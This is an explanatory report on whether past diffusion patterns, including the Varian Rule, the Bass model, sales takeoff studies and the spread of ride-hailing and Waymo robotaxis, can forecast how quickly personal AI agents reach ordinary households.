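# Do consumer technology diffusion patterns predict how fast autonomous AI agents spread?

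## What is the Varian Rule, and what does it say about AI agents?

The Varian Rule is a rule of thumb for forecasting which goods and services will spread through a society, and roughly when. In its best-known form, the rule is that middle-income people will have an equivalent of whatever rich people have today in about ten years, and poor people will have it ten years after that. Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, proposed it in 2011. He illustrated it with consumer products such as flat-screen televisions and mobile phones, and also applied it to the chauffeurs, maids and personal assistants whom rich people employ. He expected that machines would soon offer everyone else something similar.

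Companies now offer software meant to do a personal assistant's work. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) covers products from Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Instinct, and suggests that the era of personal AI agents "may at last have arrived". How quickly such products reach most households matters to human assistants, regulators and the companies paying for the software. The history of earlier consumer technology is one of the few guides forecasters have.

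### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and takes actions, such as booking, buying, sending or editing, with little supervision. If a parent is planning a child's birthday party, a chatbot can suggest bakeries and draft an invitation, while an agent can order the cake, reserve the room and send the invitations. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept throwing out groceries he had forgotten were in his kitchen and is now building his own agent.

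*Adoption* is the decision of one person, household or firm to start using a technology. *Diffusion* is the spread of that technology through a population over time. An *adoption curve* plots the share of the population using the technology over time. It is usually S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology runs out of new users.

Adoption curves count someone who has tried a technology once the same as someone who uses it every day, so they can hide large differences in *intensity of use*, or how much adopters use a technology. Semafor's *The man who is paying to see the future* profiles an extreme case, a man named Nguyen who wakes up most mornings to an agenda that his AI assistant has written. The assistant has permission to email people on his behalf, and it sometimes sets up meetings with people he has never met.

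A *reference class* is the group of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The choice of class can largely determine the forecast. A forecaster who groups AI agents with mobile phones will expect them to reach most people quickly, while one who groups them with driverless cars will expect a longer wait. Varian's rule in effect uses luxuries that spread from richer to poorer people as the reference class for a new service.

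### Two versions with different timetables

The Varian Rule starts from "what rich people have today" and predicts that middle-income people will have "something equivalent in 10 years" and poor people after "an additional decade". Varian (2011) reached it through an argument about costs in *Micromultinationals Will Run the World*, a *Foreign Policy* article. Nineteenth-century inventors had combined standard parts such as gears and belts into new machines, and programmers were now doing the same with free software components. Cloud computing had turned the fixed cost of a data centre into a variable one, so even the smallest company could afford computing that a large corporation would have envied fifteen years earlier. Varian thought the physical world would change in the same way. Only large companies had bought industrial robots because they were so big and expensive, and cheaper robots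 would make physical services cheaper too.

Varian later described the same pattern among businesses. Writing for the IMF in 2016, he said that twenty years earlier only large companies could afford sophisticated inventory systems, whereas by then every corner store tracked its sales with a cash register that was basically a personal computer with a drawer. By this account, the technology took about two decades to spread from the biggest firms to the smallest, which fits the 2011 timetable reasonably well.

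By then, though, Varian had halved the timetable. On 10 September 2013 he gave a talk called "Beyond Big Data" to the National Association for Business Economics in San Francisco, and the blog post *Privacy is sooo… yesterday* reproduces the relevant passage. In this version, it takes middle-class people five years to get what the rich have, and poor people ten. Varian said the method had worked for radio, television, dishwashers, mobile phones and flat-screen TVs, among other things.

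The 2011 timetable is twice as long as the 2013 one at each step. Under the 2011 version, a luxury of 2011 reaches middle-income households in 2021 and poor ones in 2031. Under the 2013 version, a luxury of 2013 reaches the same groups in 2018 and 2023. If the count for AI agents starts in 2026, they reach poor households in 2036 under the 2013 version and in 2046 under the 2011 version, so a forecast that cites the rule without naming the version is ambiguous by ten years.

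Varian's supporting cases are all products that did spread, so they cannot show how often luxuries stay luxuries. Rich people have owned private jets since the 1960s, and middle-income households still do not. A defender of the rule could reply that a seat on a budget airline is "something equivalent", and Varian's wording is too vague to settle whether it is. Any claim that a piece of software is equivalent to a human assistant is open to the same doubt.

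### What Varian predicted

Varian's 2011 article predicted that in ten years or less, middle-income drivers would be able to afford a substitute for chauffeurs, cars that drive themselves "at least in some circumstances". His 2013 talk was bolder. He said that everyone would have access to driverless cars in a few more years and that housecleaning robots would soon do the work of maids. He saw an existing substitute for personal assistants in Google Now, a phone service that tracked its user's email, searches and location and sent reminders about meetings and trips. Varian expected fierce competition from Apple's Siri, IBM's Watson and an assistant that Microsoft was developing, and he said these assistants would be "so useful that everyone will want one".

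Five years later, Varian was much more cautious. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Google's Hal Varian* (2018), a public interview, he gave hotel maid as an example of a job that machines would be slow to take over. Every room has a different layout, and a robot that did everything a maid does would be very hard to build, although better tools could help her. Similarly, several million dollars and several years of research might automate any one of a gardener's tasks, but automating all of them would be extremely hard. Driverless cars were still on their way, and Varian blamed the delay on "those pesky humans", the drivers and pedestrians who make city streets unpredictable. He thought the cars would come first to the most uniform environments and then spread outward.

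Varian also told the audience that demography is the only social science that can predict a decade or two ahead, and that "we don't really know where technology will be in 10 years". That is hard to reconcile with the 2011 version of his rule, which has a 10-year horizon. He may always have meant the rule as a way to prompt the imagination, without intending the dates literally, though other people have taken them more seriously.

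### How agents became the next case

Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who writes about technology and the economy, named the rule in an April 2015 *Financial Times* blog post, which is excerpted on the blog Afflictor. He wrote that someone using the rule would have foreseen Uber and the worldwide spread of smartphones. As the next candidate, he pointed to the stream of couriers and service workers who arrived each evening at the apartment buildings of San Francisco's technology elite.

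Varian named chauffeurs, maids and personal assistants, and McAfee pointed to home deliveries, but neither listed bankers. In the 2018 interview, the host, Peter Orszag, wondered whether automation might displace bankers and people with legal skills. Varian answered that he expected technology to help workers more than replace them. Applying the rule to bankers and financial advisers is therefore a later extension. It is a natural one, since rich families have long had someone to manage their money, and software that picks investments for a small fee looks like the cheap equivalent.

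The Varian Rule applies to personal AI agents without any stretching. In *On AI agents*, the media scholar Dave Karpf writes that the wealthy can afford staff to plan a child's birthday, work out travel logistics and submit paperwork, while everybody else puts up with the chores. Technology companies now promise that software agents will extend the same privilege to people of ordinary means. Karpf is sceptical of the promise and doesn't mention Varian, but his description of it nearly restates the Varian Rule.

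*Meet Aurora* (Lake, 2026) describes Aurora, an invitation-only concierge service for the very rich that costs $10,000 a year and pairs AI with human "tastemakers" to manage members' health, travel and dining. Nguyen, the man with the AI-written agenda, belongs to a class of enthusiasts who spend tens of thousands of dollars on their assistants. On a strict reading of the Varian Rule, these are what rich people have today, and the middle classes would have something like them by 2031 or 2036. But Meta's and OpenAI's cheaper agents were already out in the same autumn as Aurora, so it is hard to say which event the forecast should count from.

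### Demand, price and timing

One problem is that the rule combines claims about demand, price and timing, and each can be wrong while the others hold. People who repeat the rule tend to pick the claim they care about. The economist Paul Krugman, discussing the Apple Watch in 2015, turned it into a claim about demand, that the affluent will want roughly what only the truly rich can afford now. Krugman's version appears in a reply by Stanley (2015), of the American Civil Liberties Union, who objected on privacy grounds. McAfee's version was about price, that technical progress "quite quickly" makes expensive things cheaper. Only Varian put numbers on the timing.

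The rule's demand claim is that poorer people want what the rich have. The critic Evgeny Morozov doubted this for assistants. *Facebook isn’t a charity. The poor will pay by surrendering their data* (Morozov, 2015) complains that a free assistant serves the company that harvests its user's data. It also suggests that the rich probably employ assistants because they like free time, not because they particularly like being assisted. A poorer person with the same gadget might spend the saved hours earning money for higher insurance premiums, or filling in extra forms for a newly computerised bureaucracy. This objection applies more strongly to agents than it did to Google Now, because if a user has to watch an agent at every step, it saves little or none of the time that made a human assistant worth paying for.

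The price claim has the best record of the three, at least for electronics. In the 2018 interview, Varian recalled that satellite navigation units once cost thousands of dollars each, so only truckers and logistics firms used them. The price then fell, eventually to zero when smartphones included navigation. Photographs went from about 50 cents each for film and developing to free. Agents are less certain to follow this pattern, because someone has to pay for the computing each time an agent works. Karpf doesn't expect the masses to get digital butlers until someone explains who will pay for them.

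Demand can also stay low when price is not a barrier. Siri cost iPhone owners nothing extra from the start, yet The Economist still calls it "disappointingly moronic". A free service that does the job badly is not equivalent to a good assistant, so Siri's failure to take over people's errands is weak evidence of how they would use a better one.

The timing claim is the weakest, because the ten years cover two different processes. Poor households eventually bought the same sort of television that rich ones already had, and the ten years are the time it took for the price to fall. Rich people had employed chauffeurs for about a century before 2011, but a falling price was not going to put a chauffeur in every home. Someone first had to invent a car that drives itself. For services, the ten-year figure holds only if someone invents a substitute and its price falls in time, and the history of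 radios and flat-screen televisions doesn't show how long an invention takes.

### Doing it yourself and handing it over

Machines replace hired people in two ways that are easy to confuse. A *self-service substitute* makes it easy for customers to do the work themselves. A cash machine, for example, replaces the bank teller, but the customer chooses the amount, types the code and counts the notes. A *delegated substitute* does the hired person's work itself. In a driverless taxi, the passenger names a destination and the machine makes every driving decision.

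Varian's 2018 examples include both self-service and delegated substitutes, though he did not separate them. McDonald's ordering kiosks and modern elevators, where the passenger presses the button, are self-service, while driverless cars are delegated substitutes. Varian cited the economist James Bessen, who traced about 270 occupations from the 1950 US census and found that automation had eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Varian noted that even in that case, receptionists and security staff took over much of the operators' work, such as answering visitors' questions.

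The two kinds differ in what users must learn and trust. Cash machine customers need to learn a few steps, and they can see at once whether they got the right amount. Passengers in a driverless taxi have almost nothing to learn, but they must trust its judgement where a mistake could hurt them, and they cannot check its work until the ride is over. The law also matters, because someone must be responsible for what the machine does when no person is in charge of it.

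This affects the choice of reference class. The products behind Varian's timetable are radios, televisions, phones and dishwashers. Most of them didn't replace a hired person, and someone in the household still has to load the dishwasher, start it and put the plates away. But two of his predictions, the driverless car and the cleaning robot, were plainly delegated substitutes, so he was using the history of one kind of product to predict when another would arrive. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI. A chatbot is closer to self-service, because a parent who asks it for a list of bakeries still has to order the cake, while an agent places the order and spends the money. There are plenty of figures on how many people use chatbots, but they measure an easier decision than letting an agent act.

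## How is a past adoption curve turned into a forecast, and how well has that worked?

The Varian Rule gives one date for middle-income people and another for poor people, but it doesn't forecast adoption in the years between. Marketing researchers have a method that does. They take the adoption curve of an older product, reduce it to two or three numbers, and reuse those numbers for a new product that has no sales history. Forecasters have done this for satellite television, high-definition television and at least one new drug. Predicting the spread of AI agents from the history of the smartphone is a looser version of the same method.

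### The Bass model

Most of these forecasts rest on the Bass model, a formula for an adoption curve that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Bass supposed that people take up a product either on their own, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, or by following people who already have it.

Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, a teaching note, derive the formula from the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so in the next period. If F is the share of the eventual market that has adopted so far, that chance is p + qF. The number p, the coefficient of innovation, is the part that does not depend on anyone else. The number q, the coefficient of imitation, measures how strongly existing adopters draw in new ones. Only people who have not yet adopted, a share of 1 − F, can still do so. In a market of M eventual adopters, then:

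new adopters in a period = (p + qF) × (1 − F) × M

At launch F is zero, so all adoption is unprompted. As F rises, the first bracket grows and adoption speeds up. The second bracket shrinks at the same time and eventually slows adoption, because few people are left to persuade. The running total follows the S-curve. If q is smaller than p, sales fall from the first day, as they do for blockbuster films.

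Forecasters without better estimates often use the averages p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, usually credited to *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. Suppose 100 million households will eventually use a product. In the first year 3%, or 3 million, adopt it. In the second year F is 0.03, so each remaining household's chance of adopting is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03, about 4.1%, and 4 million of the remaining 97 million adopt. New adopters reach 8 million in the fifth year and peak at 11 million in the eighth. After ten years 78 million households have the product.

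Counted in whole years like this, the total passes 50 million early in the eighth year. Real adopters influence each other from week to week, and the continuous version of the formula allows for that. It puts the halfway point a little sooner, at ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q) = 6.6 years after the start. The table repeats the calculation for two other pairs of values.

| p | q | Years to 10% of the eventual market | Years to half | Years to 90% |
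|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.38 | 9.9 | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

Cutting p from 0.03 to 0.001 delays the halfway point by nine years. Most of that delay comes before the first tenth of the market has adopted, because so few people adopt on their own that there is almost nobody to imitate. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) found, in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, that the longer a consumer durable had spent between development and launch, the lower its p and the later its sales peaked.

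The q of 0.8 in the last row comes from *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026), where it describes voice and AI input. The evidence for it is thin because Hua cites only one article, from 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and shows no fitted curve. Hua applies the figure only to individuals trying the tools, and expects even small, technology-minded firms to need 8 to 15 years to make them the default way of working.

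If agents had started on these curves at the beginning of 2026, they would reach half their eventual market in 2030, 2032 or 2041, depending on the row. The eventual market may be smaller than the population. If only a quarter of households will ever want an agent, half the market is one household in eight.

Like any adoption curve, the basic formula ignores how intensively people use a product. It also assumes that the size of the market never changes and that adopters only ever encourage other people to adopt. Lilien and colleagues point out that bad word of mouth can make a product fail, and give the film *Waterworld* as an example. An agent that books the wrong flight would also get bad word of mouth.

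### Why early sales figures settle so little

Waiting for a few years of real sales, instead of using borrowed numbers, helps less than one would expect. The next table follows two invented products, with figures in millions. Product A is the one above, with 100 million eventual adopters. Product B has 50 million, with p = 0.06 and q = 0.46.

| Year | New adopters of A | New adopters of B | Total for A | Total for B |
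|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 78.3 | 48.4 |

For four years A and B are within 3% of each other, a difference too small for most surveys to detect. By the tenth year A has 30 million more users than B and is still growing quickly, while B has nearly stopped growing.

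Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, showed that the errors are also biased in a consistent direction. They fitted the Bass model to twelve real innovations and to simulated ones, adding later years step by step. The estimated market size tended to be close to the number of people who had adopted by the last year of data. Each 10% rise in observed adoption raised the estimated market by about 5% and lowered the estimate of q by about 10%. In conditions typical of marketing work, the method could put the market 20% too low and q 30% too high. A forecast fitted to the first two or three years of agent use will therefore tend to show too small a market and too steep a climb towards it.

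For this reason most researchers estimate the size of the market separately. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) review the options in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*. Optimism, and sometimes the wish to win a budget, biases managers' guesses. Surveys of customers' intentions do better if the forecaster discounts the answers, for instance by assuming that 96% of those who give the most enthusiastic reply will buy, and 36% of those one step below. But respondents know less about newer products, and many will not decide until they have heard from other buyers.

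The market can also grow as related technologies improve. Roman and Bertolotti (2026) model this in *Toward a new AI winter?*. Each technology in their network grows along an S-curve towards a ceiling, and progress in related technologies raises that ceiling. This seems to describe software agents better than a fixed M does, since an agent can do more errands once more shops and banks give it access. But it doesn't make forecasting easier, because the forecaster must also predict the progress of every related technology. Roman and Bertolotti also note that researchers have published few quantitative models of the spread of AI.

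### Borrowing a curve from an older product

When a product has no sales yet, forecasters usually take the Bass model's p and q from a similar product. According to the University of Notre Dame's *The Bass Model In Action*, the US Department of Energy used the model for solar batteries in 1980 and surveyed home builders to help choose the starting values. The department concluded that the batteries were not yet good enough for users to recommend, and postponed a wide launch.

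Satellite television is the best-known example of a forecast based on an older product's adoption curve. Bass and several colleagues asked managers whether subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 would grow like sales of colour televisions in the 1960s or like cable subscriptions in the 1980s. The managers chose cable, and the forecast did well, but Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) point out in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales* that it could be checked against only five observations. Earlier studies had even fewer, and one on high-definition television had none.

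Goodwin and colleagues ran a much larger test on American sales records for consumer electronics. They took p and q from 23 products launched before 1995, such as VCRs, fax machines and cordless phones, and used them to forecast annual sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. They had 210 yearly figures to check, and measured error as the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

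| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 14% |
| The single best older product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar older products | 53% |
| Regression on product characteristics | 54% |
| The single most similar older product | 65% |
| One older product picked at random | 69% |
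| Published averages for consumer electronics (two sets) | 69% and 103% |

Choosing the single most similar product did not reliably beat picking one at random. The researchers scored every product on 13 characteristics, including whether it was portable, whether it was mainly for entertainment, and how many days a person on an average income would have to work to buy it. Averaging several products helped much more than careful matching, although the gains faded after five or six. Published averages of the same kind as p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 did worst.

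These errors come from a fairly generous test. Goodwin and colleagues gave every method the true market size, calculated from later sales that a real forecaster could not have seen, and dropped older products whose sales did not fit a Bass curve. But annual sales are harder to predict than adoption because they include replacements and second sets, so a forecast of how many people use agents might do somewhat better. An error of around 50% is also similar to what companies achieved by other means, since a 1967 study of 16 firms found an average error of 49% for new consumer products.

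The forecasts were off partly because imitation had become stronger. Products launched after 1995 had a higher q than earlier ones, and the regression underestimated q by 0.26 on average. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have sped up word of mouth, and they mention other work that credits rapidly falling prices. In the worked example, raising q from 0.38 to 0.64 would cut the time to reach half the market from 6.6 years to 4.7. Forecasts based on old curves may therefore underestimate how fast new products spread, which fits the long-run shortening of adoption times that many people now extend to AI. Forecasters in 2026 have the same problem as those in 1995, who could not have known how large a correction to make.

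### The wait before sales take off

The Bass curve rises smoothly, but sales of a new kind of product usually stay near zero for years and then jump. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, called this jump the takeoff and found that annual sales rose by more than 400% on average when it happened. For 16 kinds of household product introduced after the Second World War, takeoff came an average of six years after launch, compared with 18 years for products from before the war. By then, the price of the post-war products had fallen to 63% of its original level on average, and only 1.7% of the possible market had bought one. Many products took off near a round price of $1,000, $500 or $100.

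Diffusion researchers often use sales figures only from the takeoff onwards, so their values of p and q leave out the wait between launch and takeoff. Bass suggested using the model only once adoption had reached 1–3% of its peak level. The average wait is six years, and the average curve then takes 6.6 years to reach half the eventual market, so an average product gets there about twelve and a half years after launch. The wait is easy to miss in a forecast because the 6.6 years can be counted from either the first sale or the takeoff.

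Golder and Tellis could predict the year of takeoff with an average error of 1.9 years at launch, and 1.2 years when takeoff was a year away. These errors are small compared with those in sales forecasts, and predicting takeoff is simpler because the forecaster only has to name one year.

Researchers disagree about what sets off the takeoff. Golder and Tellis found a strong link with price, but acknowledged that their explanatory variables could partly be results of the growth in sales. A study described in *strategy+business* similarly found that prices at takeoff averaged 52% of the launch price. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) instead argues that the first versions of a product sell badly because they are primitive. New firms then enter the market and improve the product, and prices may or may not fall as well. Turbojet engines,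 for example, became more expensive in their early years because they improved so much (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007). Siri's failure to catch on as an assistant is also easier to explain by quality than by price.

Growth can also stall after takeoff. The 2014 review by Goodwin and colleagues cites two studies in which many products lost a significant share of their sales after rapid growth and took several years to recover. The causes included recessions, a gap between enthusiasts and ordinary buyers, and customers waiting for a better model. A drop in new agent users would therefore be weak evidence that adoption had reached its ceiling, particularly if everyone expected much better agents the following year.

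### Products that failed

Nearly all of these numbers come from products that succeeded. The six-year wait is an average over products that took off, and the Bass values mostly come from products that stayed on the market long enough to leave a sales record. Lilien and colleagues call this a success bias, meaning borrowed curves make any new product look promising. They recommend including the chance of failure in forecasts, but add that researchers know little about how sales of failed products develop.

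A forecaster with an estimate of the chance that a product fails can correct the curve's forecast with simple arithmetic. If the curve puts a product in 78% of its market after ten years, and there is an even chance that it never catches on, the expected figure is 39%. But the actual figure would be near 78% or near zero, so a company planning factories for 39% of the market would be wrong either way. The forecaster does better to state both cases and their odds.

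Whirlpool, the appliance maker, used Golder and Tellis's takeoff model to guide the testing and launch of the Personal Valet, a cabinet that removed wrinkles and smells from clothes. It could not remove visible stains, but only about a quarter of the clothes taken to the dry cleaner had any. The Personal Valet was a self-service substitute for a paid service, with a clear use and a large company behind it, but it never became a common household appliance. Someone listing past household technologies today would probably leave it out.

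### Did household goods keep to Varian's timetable?

Testing the Varian Rule properly would require yearly figures for the share of rich, middle-income and poor households that owned each product. Varian did not give those figures. Ownership rates for the whole population can still rule out some possibilities, because if nearly everyone has a product, many poor people must have it.

The table lists American ownership figures for 2005 from Econlib (2010), an economics site, beside each product's first year of sales in the records Goodwin and colleagues used. The last column shows the worst case for the rule, in which everyone without the product belonged to the poorest fifth of the population.

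| Product | First year | Years to 2005 | Ownership in 2005 | Lowest possible share of the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour television | 1954 | 51 | 96% of households | 80% |
| VCR | 1974 | 31 | 87% of households | 35% |
| Mobile phone | 1984 | 21 | 88% of people over 15 | 40% |

Colour televisions and VCRs did reach poor households, but both of Varian's deadlines had long passed by 2005, so the figures can't show whether they arrived on time. The mobile phone is a closer test because it was 21 years old in 2005, almost exactly the 20 years that the 2011 version allows for poor people. At least two in five of the poorest had one by then, though Hua puts the time to mass saturation at more than 27 years. The 2013 version of the rule clearly fails, because it predicts that the middle class would have mobile phones by 1989 and poor people by 1994, when most Americans of any income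 did not own one.

Radio and television did better. Most American homes had a radio within about fifteen years of the first regular broadcasts in 1920, and most had a television within a decade of 1946, which is roughly the 2011 timetable for middle-income families. It is harder to say how quickly the poorest families followed.

Dishwashers are the weakest item on Varian's list and the closest to his argument about servants. Cafe Hayek's *The consumption gap between the rich and the rest of us* (2014) compares ordinary Americans with the billionaire Howard Hughes, who in 1965 surely paid servants to wash his dishes. By 2014, dishwashers were the norm in middle-income homes. This supports the idea that luxuries spread, but the dates are 49 years apart, and home dishwashers were on sale before the Second World War. Income still mattered near the end of that period. The Society Pages' *Luxury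 or Necessity* (2010) reports a survey in which rich and poor disagreed more about whether dishwashers were a necessity than they did about most other products. Mobile phones were also among the products they disagreed about most, so the survey measures attitudes better than ownership.

The difference may be partly due to what the products are for. Across 30 kinds of durable goods, time-saving products tended to grow more slowly, and for longer, than leisure products. In a regression on electronics, Goodwin and colleagues similarly found a higher q for products used mainly for entertainment. Radios and televisions are for entertainment, while dishwashers and washing machines save time, as agents would.

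Washing machines and dishwashers each replaced only part of a servant's work. The washing machine did the scrubbing and wringing, but the family still had to sort, fold and iron. The history of both appliances shows how quickly households buy a better tool.

The robot vacuum cleaner is the closest household product to a delegated substitute, since it decides for itself where to clean. Companies have sold robot vacuums since the early 2000s, about a decade before Varian told an audience that housecleaning robots would come soon. On the 2013 timetable they should have reached poor households in the early 2010s, and on the 2011 timetable in the early 2020s. Most homes still do not have one. Robot vacuums do only one of a maid's many tasks, and someone has to clear the floor first.

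### Which products are agents like?

Classifying agents as consumer technology gives little guidance on which Bass values to use. Goodwin and colleagues reanalysed published Bass values for 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics, with launch dates from 1815 to 1991. Once they allowed for launch date, market size and the length of the sales record, the groups did not differ significantly in p or q. The values varied as much within groups as between them. Forecasters also tend to choose comparisons that are recent or easy to recall, and to stick with their first choice even after seeing a better one. For agents, the first comparison to come to mind is probably the smartphone or the chatbot.

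The case for a fast curve is that agents run on phones and computers people already own, which makes them cheaper to try than any appliance. But radio and television, the products that kept best to Varian's timetable, are poor guides to agents, which are meant to save time and act on their user's behalf. The robot vacuum is a better match, and it suggests a slower spread. It is only one product, though, and averages needed five or six to become reasonably steady. The match is also imperfect, because a vacuum that misses a corner does almost no harm, while an agent can spend money or send an embarrassing email.

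## How fast did machines replace chauffeurs?

A driverless car does nearly all of a chauffeur's driving, so it tests the Varian Rule better than the robot vacuum does. It is the latest of three cheap substitutes for the chauffeur. Early motorists learned to drive themselves, and a century later smartphone apps made it cheap to hire a driver for a single trip. *Robotaxis*, taxis with no human driver, now carry passengers in some American cities.

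### Owners learn to drive

*Chauffeur* is French for a stoker, and the first chauffeurs spent much of their time keeping the machine running. Some early engines would not start until heated with a burner, and tyres punctured constantly. Horner (2021), in *’Much of the horror of motoring is centred on the chauffeur’*, describes British employers who tried to retrain their existing staff. A Devon doctor's coachman learned to drive and maintain a car in three days, but a London instructor thought coachmen over thirty would never make engineers. Men from bicycle and engineering shops usually did better.

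Around 1908 most car owners in New York State employed a chauffeur, according to Atlas Obscura's *The Insolent Chauffeurs of America's Early Automobile Era*. In 1911 the United States had 100,000 chauffeurs for 450,000 cars. The historian Kevin Borg has studied what employers called the "chauffeur problem". Chauffeurs took their employers' cars on joyrides, hired them out to theatregoers, and often collected 10% of the garage's storage fee. If a garage refused to pay, a chauffeur could damage the car and blame the garage.

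Borg traces the problem to employers' inability to tell whether a car needed a repair. Coachmen had taken commissions too, but the same employers had grown up with horses and understood what was happening. Horner doubts that the problem was as common as wealthy writers claimed, since chauffeurs who did their jobs quietly left few records.

By about 1914, new laws and closer supervision in garages had weakened the chauffeurs' position. Mechanical knowledge was also spreading, helped by the US Army during the First World War. Electric starters began to replace the hand crank in 1912, and the price of Ford's Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to below $300 by the mid-1920s. In 1929 Americans had about 23 million cars, roughly one for every five people.

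Private motoring therefore went from a rich person's hobby to an ordinary one in about twenty years, close to the 2011 version of the Varian Rule. But once cars became easy enough to start and run, owners did the chauffeur's work themselves, so the car's history is weak evidence about how fast people hand a job to a machine.

### Hired drivers become cheap

Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010 with black limousines and the slogan "Everyone's private driver". Two years later it added a cheaper service in which people drove their own cars. The phone took over booking, payment and navigation, which removed much of the skill from the job. Varian said in his 2018 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations that taxi drivers no longer had to know how to get around town.

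Pew Research Center surveys found that 15% of American adults had used a ride-hailing app by late 2015 and 36% by autumn 2018. In the 2018 survey, eight years after launch, 53% of adults with household incomes of at least $75,000 had used one, compared with 24% of those with incomes below $30,000. These rates are well ahead of the 2011 timetable and close to the 2013 one.

About two-thirds of the people who had used the apps rode less than once a month. For most users, Uber replaced an occasional taxi or a lift from a friend, and very few had anything like a private driver.

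Investors also paid part of the fare. Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019, and the data firm Rakuten Intelligence estimated that the average American ride-hailing fare rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021. A forecaster who attributed the steep curve of the mid-2010s to technology alone would have overlooked this subsidy.

Ride-hailing spread quickly partly because it didn't need a machine to replace the driver. Millions of people already had a car, a phone and some spare time, so Uber could open in a new city by recruiting them.

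### The robotaxi count

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google research project in 2009. It opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, in suburbs outside Phoenix, Arizona. The table shows its weekly rides since 2024. The national figures are Waymo's own. The California figures come from filings to the state's Public Utilities Commission, analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

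| Date | Area | Driverless rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | United States | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | United States | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | United States (six metropolitan areas) | over 400,000 |
| April 2026 | California | 330,400 |
| June 2026 | California | 315,000 |
| July–August 2026 | California | 288,000 |
| September 2026 | California | 357,000 |
| November 2026 | United States (at least 13 metropolitan areas) | over 500,000 |

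The national total quadrupled in the 18 months to February 2026, doubling about every nine months. Over the next nine months it grew by only about a quarter, even though the number of metropolitan areas more than doubled. September was still Waymo's busiest month in California, with 1,528,823 rides, 50% more than a year earlier.

Some published totals are higher. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) estimates about 4 million monthly rides nationally by scaling up a San Francisco Bay Area figure of 1.4 million by fleet size. That is almost certainly too high, because state filings show fewer than 1.3 million rides a month for all of California in July and August. Waymo's own figure implies a little over 2 million a month nationally.

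Waymo aimed for one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, and in November it was about halfway there. It had also planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during the year. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities where it operated at the end of October, compared with six metropolitan areas in February.

Robotaxis are still a very small part of ride-hailing. Lyft provided 828 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week. Uber has roughly three-quarters of the American market, which implies about 60 million rides a week for the two together. Waymo's half a million weekly rides are a little under 1% of that. But the data firm YipitData estimated that in spring 2025 Waymo already had about a quarter of the market in the part of San Francisco where it operates. A national adoption curve would average the few districts where robotaxis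 are common with the rest of the country, where almost nobody can order one.

Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles, Waymo's second-largest market by fleet size, have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to data from the firm Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Waymo may be the cause, but the timing alone cannot prove it.

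Ride counts also overstate how efficiently the cars work. From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles with no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Total miles rose 18% while rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or been positioning them for new areas. Uber and Lyft drivers also had no passenger for 38% to 46% of their miles in six American cities, according to a 2019 study that the two companies commissioned from the consultants Fehr & Peers. Waymo pays no driver for its empty miles, but it still pays for electricity and wear on the cars.

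### Was Varian right about 2021?

Varian wrote in 2011 that within ten years middle-income drivers could afford cars that drove themselves "at least in some circumstances". Whether he was right depends on how much the driver must be free to stop doing for a car to count as driving itself.

By 2021 an ordinary new Toyota Corolla could steer within its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the driver had to watch the road throughout. Varian's forecast came true early only if that counts as a car driving itself. The Corolla's system did not replace a chauffeur, because a chauffeur's passenger does not have to supervise the driving.

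Hardly any car or service met the stricter test, that the human can stop watching. Honda began leasing 100 cars in Japan in March 2021 that could take over in slow motorway traffic, priced at about $100,000. Waymo's Phoenix service met the test at a price a middle-income passenger could afford, but only within about 50 square miles of suburbs. Varian's bolder 2013 claim, that everyone would have access to driverless cars in a few more years, was wrong.

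Five years after the deadline, the forecast has come true for people who live in certain places. Waymo launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas. The service areas in Herger's table total about 1,600 square miles, roughly the size of Rhode Island, and have at least 3,800 cars. Baidu's Apollo Go runs a comparable service in Chinese cities and provided about 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025.

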